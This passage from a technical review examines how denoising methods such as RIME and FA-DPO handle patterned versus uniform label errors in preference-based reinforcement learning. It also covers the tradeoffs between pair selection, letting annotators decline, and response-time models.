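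## Tests of denoising against errors that depend on the comparison

Li and colleagues tested how well RIME, a denoising method, copes with patterned errors. They used the six tasks on which Cheng and colleagues had tested it: Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped from the DMControl benchmark, and Button Press, Sweep Into and Hammer from Meta-world, a benchmark of robot-arm tasks. A scripted teacher mislabelled 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the pairs, and they ran each condition five times. Each task had the same number of labels at every error rate, ranging from 1,000 for Walker and Cheetah to 80,000 for Hammer.

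The table shows RIME's average return at the end of training when 40% of the labels were wrong. A dash marks a combination without published results.

| Noise | Walker | Cheetah | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 120 | 309 | 1,238 |
| Magnitude | 271 | 114 | 2,907 |
| Similarity (raw distance) | 360 | 270 | 548 |
| Similarity (encodings) | 94 | 212 | – |
| Margin-dependent | 113 | 2 | 68 |
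| Hybrid of raw distance and margin | 170 | 0.04 | 362 |
| Hybrid of encodings and margin | 84 | 251 | – |
| Hybrid of magnitude and margin | 90 | 79 | – |
| Adversarial | 217 | 26 | 398 |

On Cheetah, RIME learned something from labels with uniform errors, but nothing when the errors fell on pairs with a small predicted margin, or on pairs with both a small predicted margin and a small raw distance.

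On Walker, errors on pairs of segments with a small raw distance between them did much less harm than uniform errors: the return was 360 with the former and 120 with the latter. Li and colleagues suggest that similar segments usually have similar rewards, so a wrong label on such a pair barely misleads the reward model. They describe this noise as milder than uniform noise on the robot-arm tasks too, but RIME's average return there was lower with raw-distance noise in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and error rate.

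### Why RIME catches some errors and misses others

With magnitude noise, the errors fall on pairs that differ greatly in torque or gripper movement. At a 40% error rate, RIME did better with this noise than with uniform noise on five of the six tasks, though the difference on Quadruped was negligible. Li and colleagues suppose that RIME can recognise all pairs with large torques as mislabelled. But RIME's filter uses only the loss of each label, not the torque.

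A more likely explanation is that concentrated errors leave the other labels clean. If the teacher mislabels exactly the 40% of pairs with the largest difference in torque, the remaining 60% of labels are all correct, and the reward model may learn a sound ranking from them. A flipped label on a clear pair then has a high loss, and RIME drops it.

Uniform errors at the same rate are much harder to separate from correct labels. They affect every kind of pair, so the best-fitting reward model gives the better segment a probability of only 0.6. Correct labels then have a loss of 0.51 and flipped ones a loss of 0.92. RIME's cutoff on Walker settled at 0.97 in the 2024 experiments, so it would keep both kinds of label.

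PEBBLE's results support this account. On Button Press with 40% errors, PEBBLE earned 252 with magnitude noise and 237 with uniform noise, while RIME earned 2,907 and 1,238. Errors on violent movements therefore did about as much harm as uniform errors to a reward model that trains on every label, and RIME did better with magnitude noise because it could remove those errors. RIME's much higher score with magnitude noise also suggests that the program concentrated its flips on pairs with a large difference, even though the published formula would spread them evenly if the pairs came in random order.

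Cheetah was the exception, with a return of 114 against 309. Perhaps running fast takes large torques, so the mislabelled pairs included most comparisons between running and standing still. The clean labels would then have contained little information about running.

Errors near the decision boundary, where the predicted margin is close to zero, have too low a loss to exceed RIME's cutoff. Margin-dependent noise flips every label in this range, so there are no correct labels there to offset the wrong ones.

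These errors can also become entrenched. Once the reward model assigns high probability to a wrong ranking, similar pairs no longer have a small predicted margin, so the teacher labels them correctly. But RIME then drops these correct labels because they contradict the model's prediction and so have a high loss.

On Walker, however, RIME did better with margin-dependent errors than with uniform ones at error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. One possible reason is that the reward model was better prepared on Walker, where the agent explored for 9,000 steps before the first labels arrived, compared with 2,000 on Cheetah. If the reward model already ranks clear-cut pairs correctly, pairs with a small predicted margin are more likely to be truly close, and mistakes on them matter less.

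### Close calls with a gentler teacher

Margin-dependent noise mislabels every close comparison, whereas a person would guess, so the collapse on Cheetah probably overstates the damage from human uncertainty. In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) had earlier tested RIME with a teacher that guesses. The teacher answers at random if the two segments come from episodes whose returns differ by less than 10%, 20% or 30% of the average return over the last ten episodes, depending on the setting, and correctly otherwise.

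They compared RIME, PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE with their own method, which selects pairs of segments from clearly different behaviours for the teacher to compare. Their method did better in most environments, and they describe the others as unstable and sometimes failing. RIME therefore seems to have trouble even when the errors on close comparisons are random. But the test doesn't isolate close comparisons, because the teacher's choice depends on the totals for whole episodes. Two episodes can earn the same total even if the segment from one shows a walk and the segment from the other a fall, and the teacher would guess on that easy pair too.

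Mu and colleagues also had people watch and label pairs of clips, and found that the labels matched the benchmark reward less often as the difference in return shrank. This is direct evidence that human error rates depend on the pair. It doesn't show that people are wrong more often than right on close pairs, which is an assumption of the margin-dependent noise model.

They also give a mathematical argument for why the usual way of choosing pairs makes the problem worse. Suppose several reward models estimate each return with independent errors of the same size. Their predicted probabilities then disagree most when the true returns are close, because the logistic curve is steepest near a margin of zero. A program that selects pairs by disagreement therefore tends to select pairs with close returns. All the algorithms in the 2024 RIME experiments selected pairs by disagreement.

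Simulations for language models show a similar difference between clear and close pairs. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests a variant of DPO that gives suspect labels less weight. The method detected nearly all the wrong labels when they fell on clearer pairs, but no method tested could undo wrong labels on close pairs. When the settings were tuned on clean data, the best ones mostly reduced the weight of suspect labels instead of reversing them, because reversing even a few correct labels hurt more than reversing wrong ones helped. RIME also reverses suspect labels, so it too risks doing more harm than good by reversing correct ones.

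Another of these simulations concentrated the flips along a feature unrelated to the true preference. When the features followed a Gaussian distribution, the methods behaved much as they did with random flips. With skewed features the results differed, and the new method had the lowest error on every measure. The same pattern of teacher errors can therefore be more or less harmful depending on which comparisons the data contain.

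### How often patterned errors are worse

Li and colleagues also counted how many of their noise types gave RIME a lower average return than uniform noise did. The table shows the shares over three tasks per benchmark, with eight noise types on DMControl and five on Meta-world.

| Benchmark | 10% errors | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMControl | 83% | 46% | 75% | 67% |
| Meta-world | 100% | 67% | 87% | 73% |

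(They give 53% for Meta-world at a 20% error rate, but their own averages give 67%, because four noise types were worse than uniform noise on both Hammer and Button Press, not three.)

These counts ignore the size of the differences. Of the 96 comparisons on DMControl, 65 favour uniform noise, but the gap exceeds the larger of the two standard deviations in only 11 of them. The gap is also that large in 6 of the 31 comparisons that go the other way, all on Walker. This threshold is lenient, because with five runs per condition, a gap of one standard deviation is only about 1.6 times its standard error.

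The comparisons are also not independent, because all eight types on DMControl are compared with the same five uniform-noise runs for a given task and error rate. If those runs went well by chance, every other type looks harmful. On Cheetah, for example, all eight types were worse than uniform noise at a 10% error rate, but only one of the gaps was larger than the standard deviation.

The Walker results depend especially on this baseline. With 1,000 labels and uniform errors, Cheng and colleagues had reported returns of 894 at a 20% error rate and 741 at 30%. The later runs with the same number of labels reached only 633 and 363. If the older figures were the baseline, all eight noise types would be worse than uniform noise at both rates, instead of one type at 20% and two at 30%. The settings may differ, so it wouldn't be fair to replace one set of runs with the other, but the conclusion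 for Walker isn't settled. On Quadruped with 30% errors, the two studies report similar returns of 301 and 313.

The hybrids produced the lowest return in 10 of the 12 DMControl conditions. But for the hybrid of magnitude and margin, the experimenters apparently chose the most harmful weight for each condition, and with so few runs, the lowest of several averages is low partly by chance. PEBBLE also did worse with this hybrid than with uniform noise in 11 of 12 conditions. Unless the weights were tuned for PEBBLE too, this selection alone is unlikely to explain the effect.

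### Does it help to leave the filter out?

Li and colleagues write in their abstract that a method without denoising can outperform a noise-robust one in most settings. They compared RIME with PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, which encourages the agent to explore where the learned reward is uncertain. They report that RIME did not come first in 94% of cases on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped.

The figures are lower, at 81%, 50% and 28%, when calculated from the published averages with uniform noise included. More importantly, this comparison is between RIME and the best of three other methods, chosen for each condition after the results were known. If all four methods were equally good, each would fail to come first 75% of the time. RIME came first in 45 of the 96 conditions, more often than any other method. Comparing two methods at a time is more informative, because someone training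 a robot has to choose one method in advance.

RIME is built on PEBBLE, so PEBBLE is the natural baseline. The next table shows the number of conditions in which RIME had a higher average return than PEBBLE. It covers the types of patterned noise with results for both methods, seven on DMControl and four on Meta-world.

| Task | Patterned noise | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | 20 of 28 | 1 of 4 |
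| Cheetah | 10 of 28 | 3 of 4 |
| Quadruped | 24 of 28 | 4 of 4 |
| Button Press | 15 of 16 | 4 of 4 |
| Sweep Into | 15 of 16 | 4 of 4 |
| Hammer | 9 of 16 | 4 of 4 |

RIME, the filtered method, usually did better than PEBBLE under patterned noise, winning 54 of 84 comparisons on DMControl and 39 of 48 on Meta-world. It also beat RUNE in 51 of the 84 DMControl conditions. The clear exception is Cheetah, where PEBBLE won 18 of 28 comparisons. RIME's advantage on DMControl also disappeared at a 40% error rate, where it won 10 of 21. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

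RIME's performance also depends on the type of noise. Across all six tasks, it beat PEBBLE in 23 of 24 conditions with magnitude noise, 18 with raw-distance noise, 16 with margin-dependent noise and 14 with the hybrid of raw distance and margin. This order fits the explanation above, since RIME did best where wrong labels should have a high loss.

Comparing the two methods on margin-dependent noise and the hybrids is complicated because these errors depend on the current reward model. RIME and PEBBLE therefore get different wrong labels, even though the error rate and the rule that produces the errors are the same.

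### When the filter does the harm

A type of noise that lowers RIME's return isn't necessarily harder to learn from in general. The clearest example is Hammer with the hybrid of raw distance and margin.

| Hammer | RIME | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| 20% errors, uniform | 2,616 | 1,608 |
| 20% errors, hybrid | 954 | 2,129 |
| 30% errors, uniform | 2,391 | 437 |
| 30% errors, hybrid | 821 | 1,584 |

At a 20% error rate, RIME's return fell by nearly two thirds when the noise changed from uniform to hybrid, while PEBBLE's rose by about a third. Their returns also moved in opposite directions at 30%. Since hybrid noise was less harmful to PEBBLE than uniform noise, something in RIME must have made it more harmful to that method.

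RIME's filter is the most likely cause. Suppose the teacher labels 100 pairs, of which 20 are close calls and 80 are clear. Hybrid errors at a rate of 20% might all fall on the close calls, leaving every clear label correct. Uniform errors at the same rate would flip about 16 clear labels and 4 close ones. PEBBLE trains on every label, so it should do better with the hybrid errors, where the wrong labels concern small differences. With uniform errors, RIME can remove most of the 16 wrong labels on clear pairs. With hybrid errors, there is almost nothing for its filter to find, but the filter still drops correct labels that the reward model hasn't yet learned to predict.

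Those dropped labels may matter most, because PEBBLE can use them to correct wrong rankings. RIME's other addition, the warm start, could also contribute to the harm, but RIME used the same warm start when it beat PEBBLE under uniform noise. A count of the correct and flipped labels that RIME dropped would settle the matter, but Li and colleagues don't report one.

Cheetah shows the same pattern. At all four error rates, PEBBLE did better with the same hybrid than with uniform noise, and RIME did worse. PEBBLE's lead over RIME with the hybrid was larger than either method's standard deviation each time. At a 40% error rate, PEBBLE scored 280 and RIME scored 0.04.

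The contrast extends to other types of noise on the robot-arm tasks. RIME's return was lower with patterned noise than with uniform noise in 37 of 48 conditions, while PEBBLE's was lower in 12. Part of this difference could be a floor effect, because PEBBLE's return was already low at high error rates. But at error rates of 10% and 20%, where PEBBLE still learned something, RIME's return was lower with patterned noise in 19 of 24 conditions and PEBBLE's in 5. The difference was smaller on DMControl, where RIME's return was lower in 58 of 84 conditions and PEBBLE's in 48.

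On the robot-arm tasks, patterned errors mostly did less harm than uniform ones to PEBBLE, which trusts every label. They also made RIME's filter less useful, which reduced its lead over PEBBLE and sometimes put PEBBLE ahead on Hammer. On Button Press with 30% errors, RIME earned about 11 times as much reward as PEBBLE under uniform noise and about twice as much under hybrid noise.

### Errors designed to pass the filter

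Adversarial noise, which targets RIME's filter, was worse than uniform noise in all 12 conditions on the robot-arm tasks and was the worst of the five noise types in 9 of them. On Quadruped with 30% errors, it cut RIME's return from 313 to 85.

On Walker, however, RIME did better with adversarial noise than with uniform noise at every error rate. At a 20% error rate, it scored 822 with adversarial noise and 633 with uniform noise. Li and colleagues found this surprising and suggest that the method's ability to remove noise varies between tasks. The low Walker baseline probably explains some of the difference.

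Another possible reason is that, under this loss function, a label with a low loss passes the filter easily but has little influence on the reward model. In the earlier batch of five invented pairs, the adversarial flip had a loss of 0.26 and a push of strength 0.23, while the margin-dependent flip had a loss of 0.74 and a push of 0.52. An adversarial label mostly reinforces a mistake the reward model has already made, and there is little to reinforce if the model makes few serious mistakes. The label's main harm is that it replaces a correct one that could have fixed the mistake.

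The effects of adversarial and margin-dependent noise, each measured relative to uniform noise, had a correlation of 0.57. Some correlation is expected because the two noise rules converge as the reward model improves. The wrong labels that are hardest to detect aren't always the most damaging, so a better attack on training would have to balance a label's chance of passing the filter against the size of its effect on training.

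### Tests with vision-language models

All of these errors come from formulas. To see how a real teacher's mistakes compare, Li and colleagues used three sizes of Qwen 2.5 VL to label pairs of images. They then repeated the training with a scripted teacher that made uniform errors at the same rate. Returns in CartPole are negative, and values closer to zero are better.

| Task and model | Error rate | Return with the model's labels | Return with uniform errors |
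|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 7B | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole, 32B | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole, 72B | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Soccer, 7B | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Soccer, 32B | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Soccer, 72B | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

The smallest model's labels in CartPole were barely more accurate than guessing, yet the agent learned fairly well from them. The agent failed completely when errors occurred at the same rate but were spread evenly across comparisons. The usual explanation is that the labeling model mostly erred on pairs of nearly identical images, so the reward model still learned to distinguish a tilted pole from an upright one.

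The error rate of 45.8% makes this more puzzling. If the model guessed on similar pairs and was right about all the others, it would have guessed on about 92% of the pairs. Either the two options in almost every pair looked alike, which is possible once the agent keeps the pole nearly upright, or the model was wrong more often than right on some pairs. Even in the first case, 1,000 labels would include about 84 correct labels on clear pairs. By contrast, under the measure used earlier, 1,000 labels with uniform errors at this rate carry only as much information as about 5 clean ones.

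At the lower error rates in CartPole, uniform errors did less harm than the model's own errors. Perhaps the larger models' few mistakes were more systematic, but each of these conditions had only one run. That also makes it hard to support Li and colleagues' suggestion that the smallest model can teach more effectively than the larger ones. The smallest model may have led to faster learning, but the final return improved with the accuracy of the labels.

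In the football task, no agent learned to score reliably with either kind of error. The medium-sized model had the highest return. Uniform errors gave better results for two of the models and worse results for the third. Because the policies failed and most results came from single runs, these numbers don't show which kind of error is harder.

The study concludes that the models' errors are feature-dependent and resemble similarity noise. The CartPole result and the examples of mislabelled images make feature dependence plausible, but testing the resemblance to similarity noise would require error rates for pairs with different degrees of similarity. *RL-VLM-F* (2024), which introduced the labelling procedure, does report the accuracy of its model's labels by how far the two images differ in progress towards the goal. The labels were right more often than wrong on every task, and accurate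 enough to train a good policy.

A teacher's error rate on one task is a poor guide to its error rate on another. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) tested several vision-language models on 100 pairs of images per task. Gemini 2.0 Flash was right more than 70% of the time on every task. Phi-3.5-Vision-Instruct reached 90% on milking a cow and shearing a sheep, but it did not do well on every task. With 100 pairs, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points. The models are also fairly old.

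Researchers still use random label flips to study how much a model's mistakes matter. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model's preferences to give an agent partial credit on top of a sparse reward. To measure the effect of label quality, the paper replaces the model with a scripted teacher that flips labels at a fixed rate. When fewer than half of the labels were correct, agents tended to learn more slowly at first than with the sparse reward alone. In the CartPole results, however, two teachers with the same error rate produced returns of −201 and −2,237, which suggests that a random-flip teacher can be a badly misleading substitute for a model.

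The same paper points out that the right label can be unclear. If the gripper is closer to the handle in one image and the door is further open in the other, the better image depends on which kind of progress counts more. The scripted teacher uses a fixed rule that compares the door first. A model that weighs the two differently would make consistent "errors" on exactly these pairs, which random flips can't reproduce.

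### Later tests mix several kinds of error

Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments independently. Two robotics papers from the summer of 2026 use more varied errors than a fixed rate of random flips, but both build on *B-Pref*'s simulated teachers. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) combines all five kinds of imperfection in one teacher, so short memory, randomness on close calls and a final random flip can all affect the same label. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) instead picks one of the five at random for each label, and its teachers rate single segments as good or bad.

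Such mixtures are probably closer to a real crowd's errors than any single type of error is, but a poor result doesn't show which type caused it. A filter might remove the random flips and fail on the close calls, and the average score would hide both effects.

A reward model's accuracy can also hide the damage from wrong labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained language reward models on Anthropic's preference data after swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels at random. The models' average margin shrank at much lower swap rates than their accuracy at picking the preferred answer did. The margin fell to half its original size at a swap rate of 16% for a small model and 33% for a larger one. The formula for close pairs predicts this at 25%.

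Even purely random errors left a pattern in the learned reward. When half of the labels were swapped, so that they carried no information, the model's scores still correlated with answer length (0.39, compared with 0.16 for clean labels). A filter that relies on such a model's predictions would tend to keep labels that favour longer answers, so the errors that remain after filtering could depend on length even if the original errors were random.

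## Methods that use knowledge of where errors fall

RIME uses loss to identify wrong labels, so it misses wrong labels on pairs that the reward model can't yet separate. Someone who knows what kind of pair confuses the teacher could look for errors among those pairs, whatever the labels' loss, but that knowledge is hard to get.

### Dropping the pairs most likely to be wrong

Li and colleagues tested the simplest such method on Walker, with a teacher who mislabels similar segments. They added a rule to RIME that ranks the pairs by similarity and leaves the most similar ones out of training. One version was given the error rate and dropped that share of the pairs, so at 30% errors it kept 70%. The other, without the rate, always kept the least similar half.

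Dropping the known share beat plain RIME at every error rate. Always keeping half helped when 30% or 40% of the labels were wrong. The size of the gains is hard to judge, because Li and colleagues show only learning curves and don't say whether they measured similarity by raw distance or by encodings.

These results follow almost directly from how the program creates the errors. If it flips the labels of the most similar pairs, ranking pairs by the same similarity finds every flipped label. With 1,000 labels and 40% errors, dropping the known share leaves 600 labels and keeping half leaves 500, all of them correct. At 10% errors, keeping half needlessly discards 400 correct labels. The experiment therefore measures how much a perfect filter would help, and confirms that RIME falls far short of one. In this simulation, reversing the suspect labels would work better than dropping them, since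 all 1,000 would then be correct. Reversing would gain nothing if the labels came from a person who guesses on similar pairs.

Li and colleagues concede that knowing the type of error is "rather a strict assumption". A wrong guess about the type can raise the error rate. Suppose 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong and the program drops the 200 most similar pairs. If the errors are uniform, about 160 of the remaining 800 labels are wrong, so the error rate is still 20%. If the teacher instead errs on pairs that differ greatly in torque, and the program drops none of those pairs, the error rate rises to 25%.

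When the teacher is a script, the experimenter knows what type of errors it makes. With a human teacher, the experimenter would have to measure this by asking the person to compare pairs with known answers, at several levels of similarity. This is possible on a practice task, but the person might make different mistakes on the real one.

### A flip probability for each pair

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate the error rates from the labels themselves. Their method for language models, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), puts the error rate into the likelihood, but with a separate error probability $\varepsilon_x$ for each pair $x$. If the language model gives the labelled answer a probability $p$ of being preferred, the loss is

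$$L = -\ln\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x\,(1-p)\big], \qquad \varepsilon_x = \sigma\big(w \cdot h(x) + w_0\big).$$

Here $h(x)$ is a list of six features, and training adjusts the weights $w$ and $w_0$. The features are the average and absolute difference, across the two answers, of length, log-probability under the language model, and implicit reward. Long or improbable text is tiring to judge, and a small difference in reward suggests a hard choice. Swapping the two answers leaves all six features unchanged, so the error probability does not depend on their order.

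Training alternates between the two models:

1. The program warms up the language model with ordinary DPO.
2. It draws a batch of pairs, holds the language model fixed and adjusts the weights of the flip model to lower the loss.
3. It then holds the flip model fixed and adjusts the language model on the same loss.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with new batches.

The warm-up relies on networks' tendency to learn regular patterns before exceptions. When 20% of the labels in one dataset were flipped, accuracy was 97% to 99% with the warm-up and 77% to 85% without it.

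The effect of a label depends on its estimated error probability. Suppose the language model rates two answers as equally good. A label with an error probability of 0.1 pushes the margin towards the labelled answer with a strength of 0.40. At 0.5 the label has no effect, and at 0.9 it pushes equally hard in the opposite direction. FA-DPO can therefore ignore or reverse labels, as RIME does, but it uses the pair's features as well as the model's prediction.

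Xu and colleagues tested FA-DPO by flipping labels in two datasets. They scored every pair with a separate logistic model, built on the same kinds of features, and flipped all labels with a score above 0.8. FA-DPO's own flip model used only the length features, so that it didn't exactly match the model used to flip the labels. The table shows the percentage of clean test pairs that Pythia 1B, a small language model, ranked correctly. The unbiased loss is the one from Chowdhury and colleagues, with a single error rate.

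| Dataset and method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, ordinary DPO | 68.2 | 61.8 | 58.6 | 55.4 | 51.9 |
| UltraFeedback, unbiased loss | 70.1 | 65.9 | 61.7 | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| UltraFeedback, FA-DPO | 73.1 | 67.2 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 70.8 |
| HH_Golden, ordinary DPO | 98.9 | 93.5 | 83.5 | 73.3 | 58.6 |
| HH_Golden, unbiased loss | 96.8 | 96.7 | 87.8 | 73.7 | 56.8 |
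| HH_Golden, FA-DPO | 99.6 | 99.2 | 98.1 | 99.0 | 98.8 |

Larger models showed similar gains. With 40% of the UltraFeedback labels flipped, FA-DPO raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 65% to 79%, and its win rate against the starting model from 56% to 69%.

Oddly, FA-DPO did better on UltraFeedback with 40% of the labels flipped than with 10%, probably because the program flips every label in one region of the feature space. Once the flip model has found that region, it can reverse all the labels there and lose almost nothing. An annotator who mislabels 30% of long answers leaves no such region, so the method could at best give those labels less weight.

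The runs without added flips are a better guide to natural errors. In those runs, the flip model used all six features. On UltraFeedback, accuracy was 5 percentage points higher than with ordinary DPO, but the win rate was 67% for both.

FA-DPO does not need the error rate as an input, but someone has to choose features that predict labelling mistakes. For robot clips, these might include how similar the two segments are or how much of the scene the gripper hides. The designer of the labelling interface could probably suggest good features.

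### Telling an error from a close call

Even with good features, the labels may not be enough to tell whether a pair is error-prone or merely close. In the earlier example, A won 65% of the labels, which fits either a margin of 0.62 with no errors or a margin of 1.95 with a 30% error rate.

Overlapping comparisons can separate the two explanations if the error rate is constant. The earlier apparent margins were 0.99 for A over B, 0.99 for B over C and 1.32 for A over C, so the first two don't sum to the third. If all three pairs share one error rate, only a rate of 20% explains these margins, and A's true margin over C is 4. But if the rates can differ, the same labels also fit a teacher who makes no errors on the first two pairs and errs 12% of the time on the third, which makes A's true margin over C only 2. More labels on these pairs can't show which explanation is correct.

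FA-DPO limits the possible error patterns by assuming that the error probabilities depend on a few features. Xu and colleagues prove that training recovers the correct preferences if the error probabilities are correct, and that the flip model recovers the correct feature weights if the preferences are correct. Neither proof covers what happens in practice, where each model learns from the other's imperfect estimates.

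The proof for the flip model also requires every true preference probability to differ from one half by at least a fixed amount. When two answers are equally good, the labels split evenly however often the teacher errs, so they contain no information about the error rate. Before adding flips in the UltraFeedback experiments, Xu and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by removing all pairs whose quality scores differed by 0.5 or less, which left 42,400 of 61,100 training pairs.

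A method that mistakes a close choice for a likely labeling error distorts the reward. Suppose two answers have a true reward margin of 0.2 and the annotator makes no errors, but the flip model assigns the pair an error probability of 40% because the predicted margin is small. To fit the labels, the language model then has to raise the margin to about 1.1, which turns a nearly even choice into a fairly clear one.

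### Letting the teacher decline

A teacher often notices that a question is too hard, and can say so if the interface allows it. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) found that adding an "About Equal" option consistently reduced the number of wrong answers. In the human test of *DAPPER* (2025), a method that generates easily distinguished robot behaviours, people called about 60% of the most similar pairs indistinguishable. When people chose one, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of similarity.

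To illustrate the value of this option, suppose people answer only 40 of 100 very similar pairs, with 20% errors. By the measure used earlier, those 40 labels carry as much information as 11 clean ones. If the interface forces an answer and people guess on the other 60 pairs, the overall error rate rises to 38%. Because nothing marks which labels are guesses, all 100 together carry only as much information as about 4 clean ones.

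Here only the teacher needs to know where errors are likely, but teachers make some errors without feeling any doubt. A person who doesn't see the ball behind the goalpost has no reason to decline. The vision-language models that Li and colleagues tested could also give "unsure" as an answer, yet up to 46% of their labels were wrong.

It also matters whether the program records a skipped pair as a tie or drops it. Results with "skip" teachers are hard to compare because the word has several meanings. In B-Pref, the teacher skips pairs in which both segments are poor. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a skip teacher that discards a random 10% of pairs. Neither teacher skips a pair because the two segments are hard to tell apart.

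### Choosing pairs that people can tell apart

Questions that the teacher declines still take up the teacher's time, so a program should avoid asking them. The usual rule, selecting pairs by disagreement, tends to produce more of these questions because it favours close pairs. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics* uses this rule in all its experiments, on the grounds that it reliably gave the best policies among the selection rules in B-Pref.

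Mu and colleagues adjusted the rule in their 2024 method. It scores each pair by

$$(1 + \text{difference in estimated return})\,(1 + \text{disagreement}),$$

with both quantities scaled to between 0 and 1. A pair with a difference of 0.1 and the maximum disagreement scores 2.2. A pair with a difference of 0.8 and a disagreement of only 0.5 scores 2.7, so the program asks about that one first.

Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CLARIFY*, instead learn from the teacher which pairs are too hard to compare. Their method works offline, picking pairs from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour. The scripted teacher skips a pair if the difference in return is below a set fraction of an average segment's return, 50% in the results below. An encoder turns each segment into a list of numbers. Training moves two segments closer together if the teacher skipped the pair and further apart if the teacher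 could choose. A second loss groups preferred segments together and rejected segments together. The program then favours pairs at distances where the teacher has usually given a clear answer, and selects those with the most disagreement.

The table shows the percentage of questions that the scripted teacher could answer. OPRL selects pairs by disagreement alone, and MR is a plain reward model without that rule.

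| Method | Dial Turn | Hammer | Sweep Into | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLARIFY | 76 | 63 | 69 | 47 |
| MR | 47 | 50 | 37 | 36 |
| OPRL | 32 | 13 | 26 | 16 |

Selection by disagreement gave the teacher by far the most unanswerable questions, as the theory predicts. Yet OPRL, which selects this way, trained better agents than MR on all nine tasks. On Sweep Into, for example, OPRL succeeded in 61% of attempts, MR in 23% and CLARIFY in 68%. OPRL also averages several reward models, which may explain part of its advantage over MR, but the few questions the teacher could answer were probably very informative.

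In a smaller test, people labelled Walker clips, with 100 labels per run and three runs per method. They gave a preference on 63% of CLARIFY's pairs and agreed with the benchmark on 87% of those. With OPRL, they gave a preference on 53% of pairs and agreed with the benchmark on 67% of those. The average return was 421 with CLARIFY and 266 with OPRL. By the measure used earlier, 100 of CLARIFY's questions gave as much information as 28 clean labels, and 100 of OPRL's gave as much as 4. However, this measure ignores whether the reward model could already have predicted the answers, which is the main objection to easy questions.

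When Mu and colleagues went further and selected only the pairs most likely to be clear, the success rate fell from 78% to 61% on Dial Turn and from 68% to 49% on Sweep Into. They suspect that the selected pairs were too similar.

*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) balances the two aims in a more principled way. It scores a question by how much the answer should reveal about the reward, which equals the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own uncertainty when answering. Suppose the robot considers two possible rewards equally likely. On one pair, the person is equally likely to choose A or B under either reward. On another, the person would choose A with 95% probability under the first reward and B with 95% probability under the second. The robot's uncertainty is 1 bit on both pairs, while the person's is 1 bit on the first and 0.29 bits on the second. The first question therefore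 scores 0 bits and the second scores 0.71 bits.

In user studies on two simulated tasks and a physical robot, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* found that people considered such questions easier than those from an older rule, which often produced indistinguishable pairs. However, the calculation needs a model of how people answer. If people confuse clips that look alike but the model is based only on returns, the robot will overestimate the value of some questions.

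### Asking twice and timing the answer

Repeating some questions takes little effort and helps show where a teacher is unreliable. Suppose the program repeats 100 questions and the teacher changes 20 answers. If the teacher slips independently with probability $e$ on clear pairs, two answers differ with probability $2e(1-e)$. Setting this equal to 20% gives an error rate of about 11%. Some changes will come from close calls, so the true rate of slips is probably lower. Sorting the repeated pairs by similarity would show whether the changes concentrate on similar clips, which is roughly the information that Li and colleagues' dropping rule requires. Repeating questions doesn't require correct answers for comparison, but it can't detect a mistake that the teacher makes both times.

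Repeats can't separate a slip from a close call on a single pair, because they only measure each segment's share of the labels more precisely. Response times might. The drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decisions in psychology, assumes that a person gathers noisy evidence until it passes a threshold. In the version that *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses, the evidence starts at zero and drifts at a speed equal to the margin $m$, and the person answers when it reaches $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$. The probability of choosing A is then $\sigma(m)$, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The average evidence at the end, $\sigma(m)-\tfrac12$, must equal the drift multiplied by the average time $T$, so

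$$T = \frac{\sigma(m) - \frac12}{m}.$$

| Margin | Better segment chosen | Average time (model units) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.245 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.190 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.083 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.050 |

A few hundred labels are too few to distinguish a margin of 6 from one of 10, but the average response times at those margins differ by 40%. On close pairs, labels are more informative and response times add little, because the average time is 0.25 at a margin of zero and almost the same at 0.5.

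Response times could also help to show whether the labels for a pair are split because of errors or because the two options are close. When A wins 65% of the labels, the average time is 0.242 if there are no errors and 0.193 if the error rate is 30%, assuming that errors reverse the answer without changing the time. Response times vary a lot, so telling these two cases apart on one pair would take roughly 70 answers, though a reward model could pool the evidence from many pairs.

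The theoretical case for using response times is fairly strong. *In-Context Reward Adaptation* proves that a model given only a new person's choices can't always adapt to a reward it hasn't seen before, and that adding response times removes this obstacle. The result assumes several independent annotators who share the same reward. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) derives a loss for which small errors in the model of response times don't bias the learned reward. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times as a signal of how strong a preference is.

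A labelling program can record response times without extra effort, but someone has to work out what they mean for each annotator, because careful people are slow on every pair and tired people may be fast and wrong. If two video clips look the same until the robot falls at the end of one, the annotator will answer late however much better the other clip is.

### What close pairs are worth

Most of these methods give close pairs less influence, which limits what the reward model can learn. Suppose a robot can fall, walk or walk smoothly. Over a segment, walking earns 3 more reward than falling, and walking smoothly earns 3.5 more than falling. The program drops the comparison between the two walks, which people often get wrong, and uses only the comparisons of each with falling.

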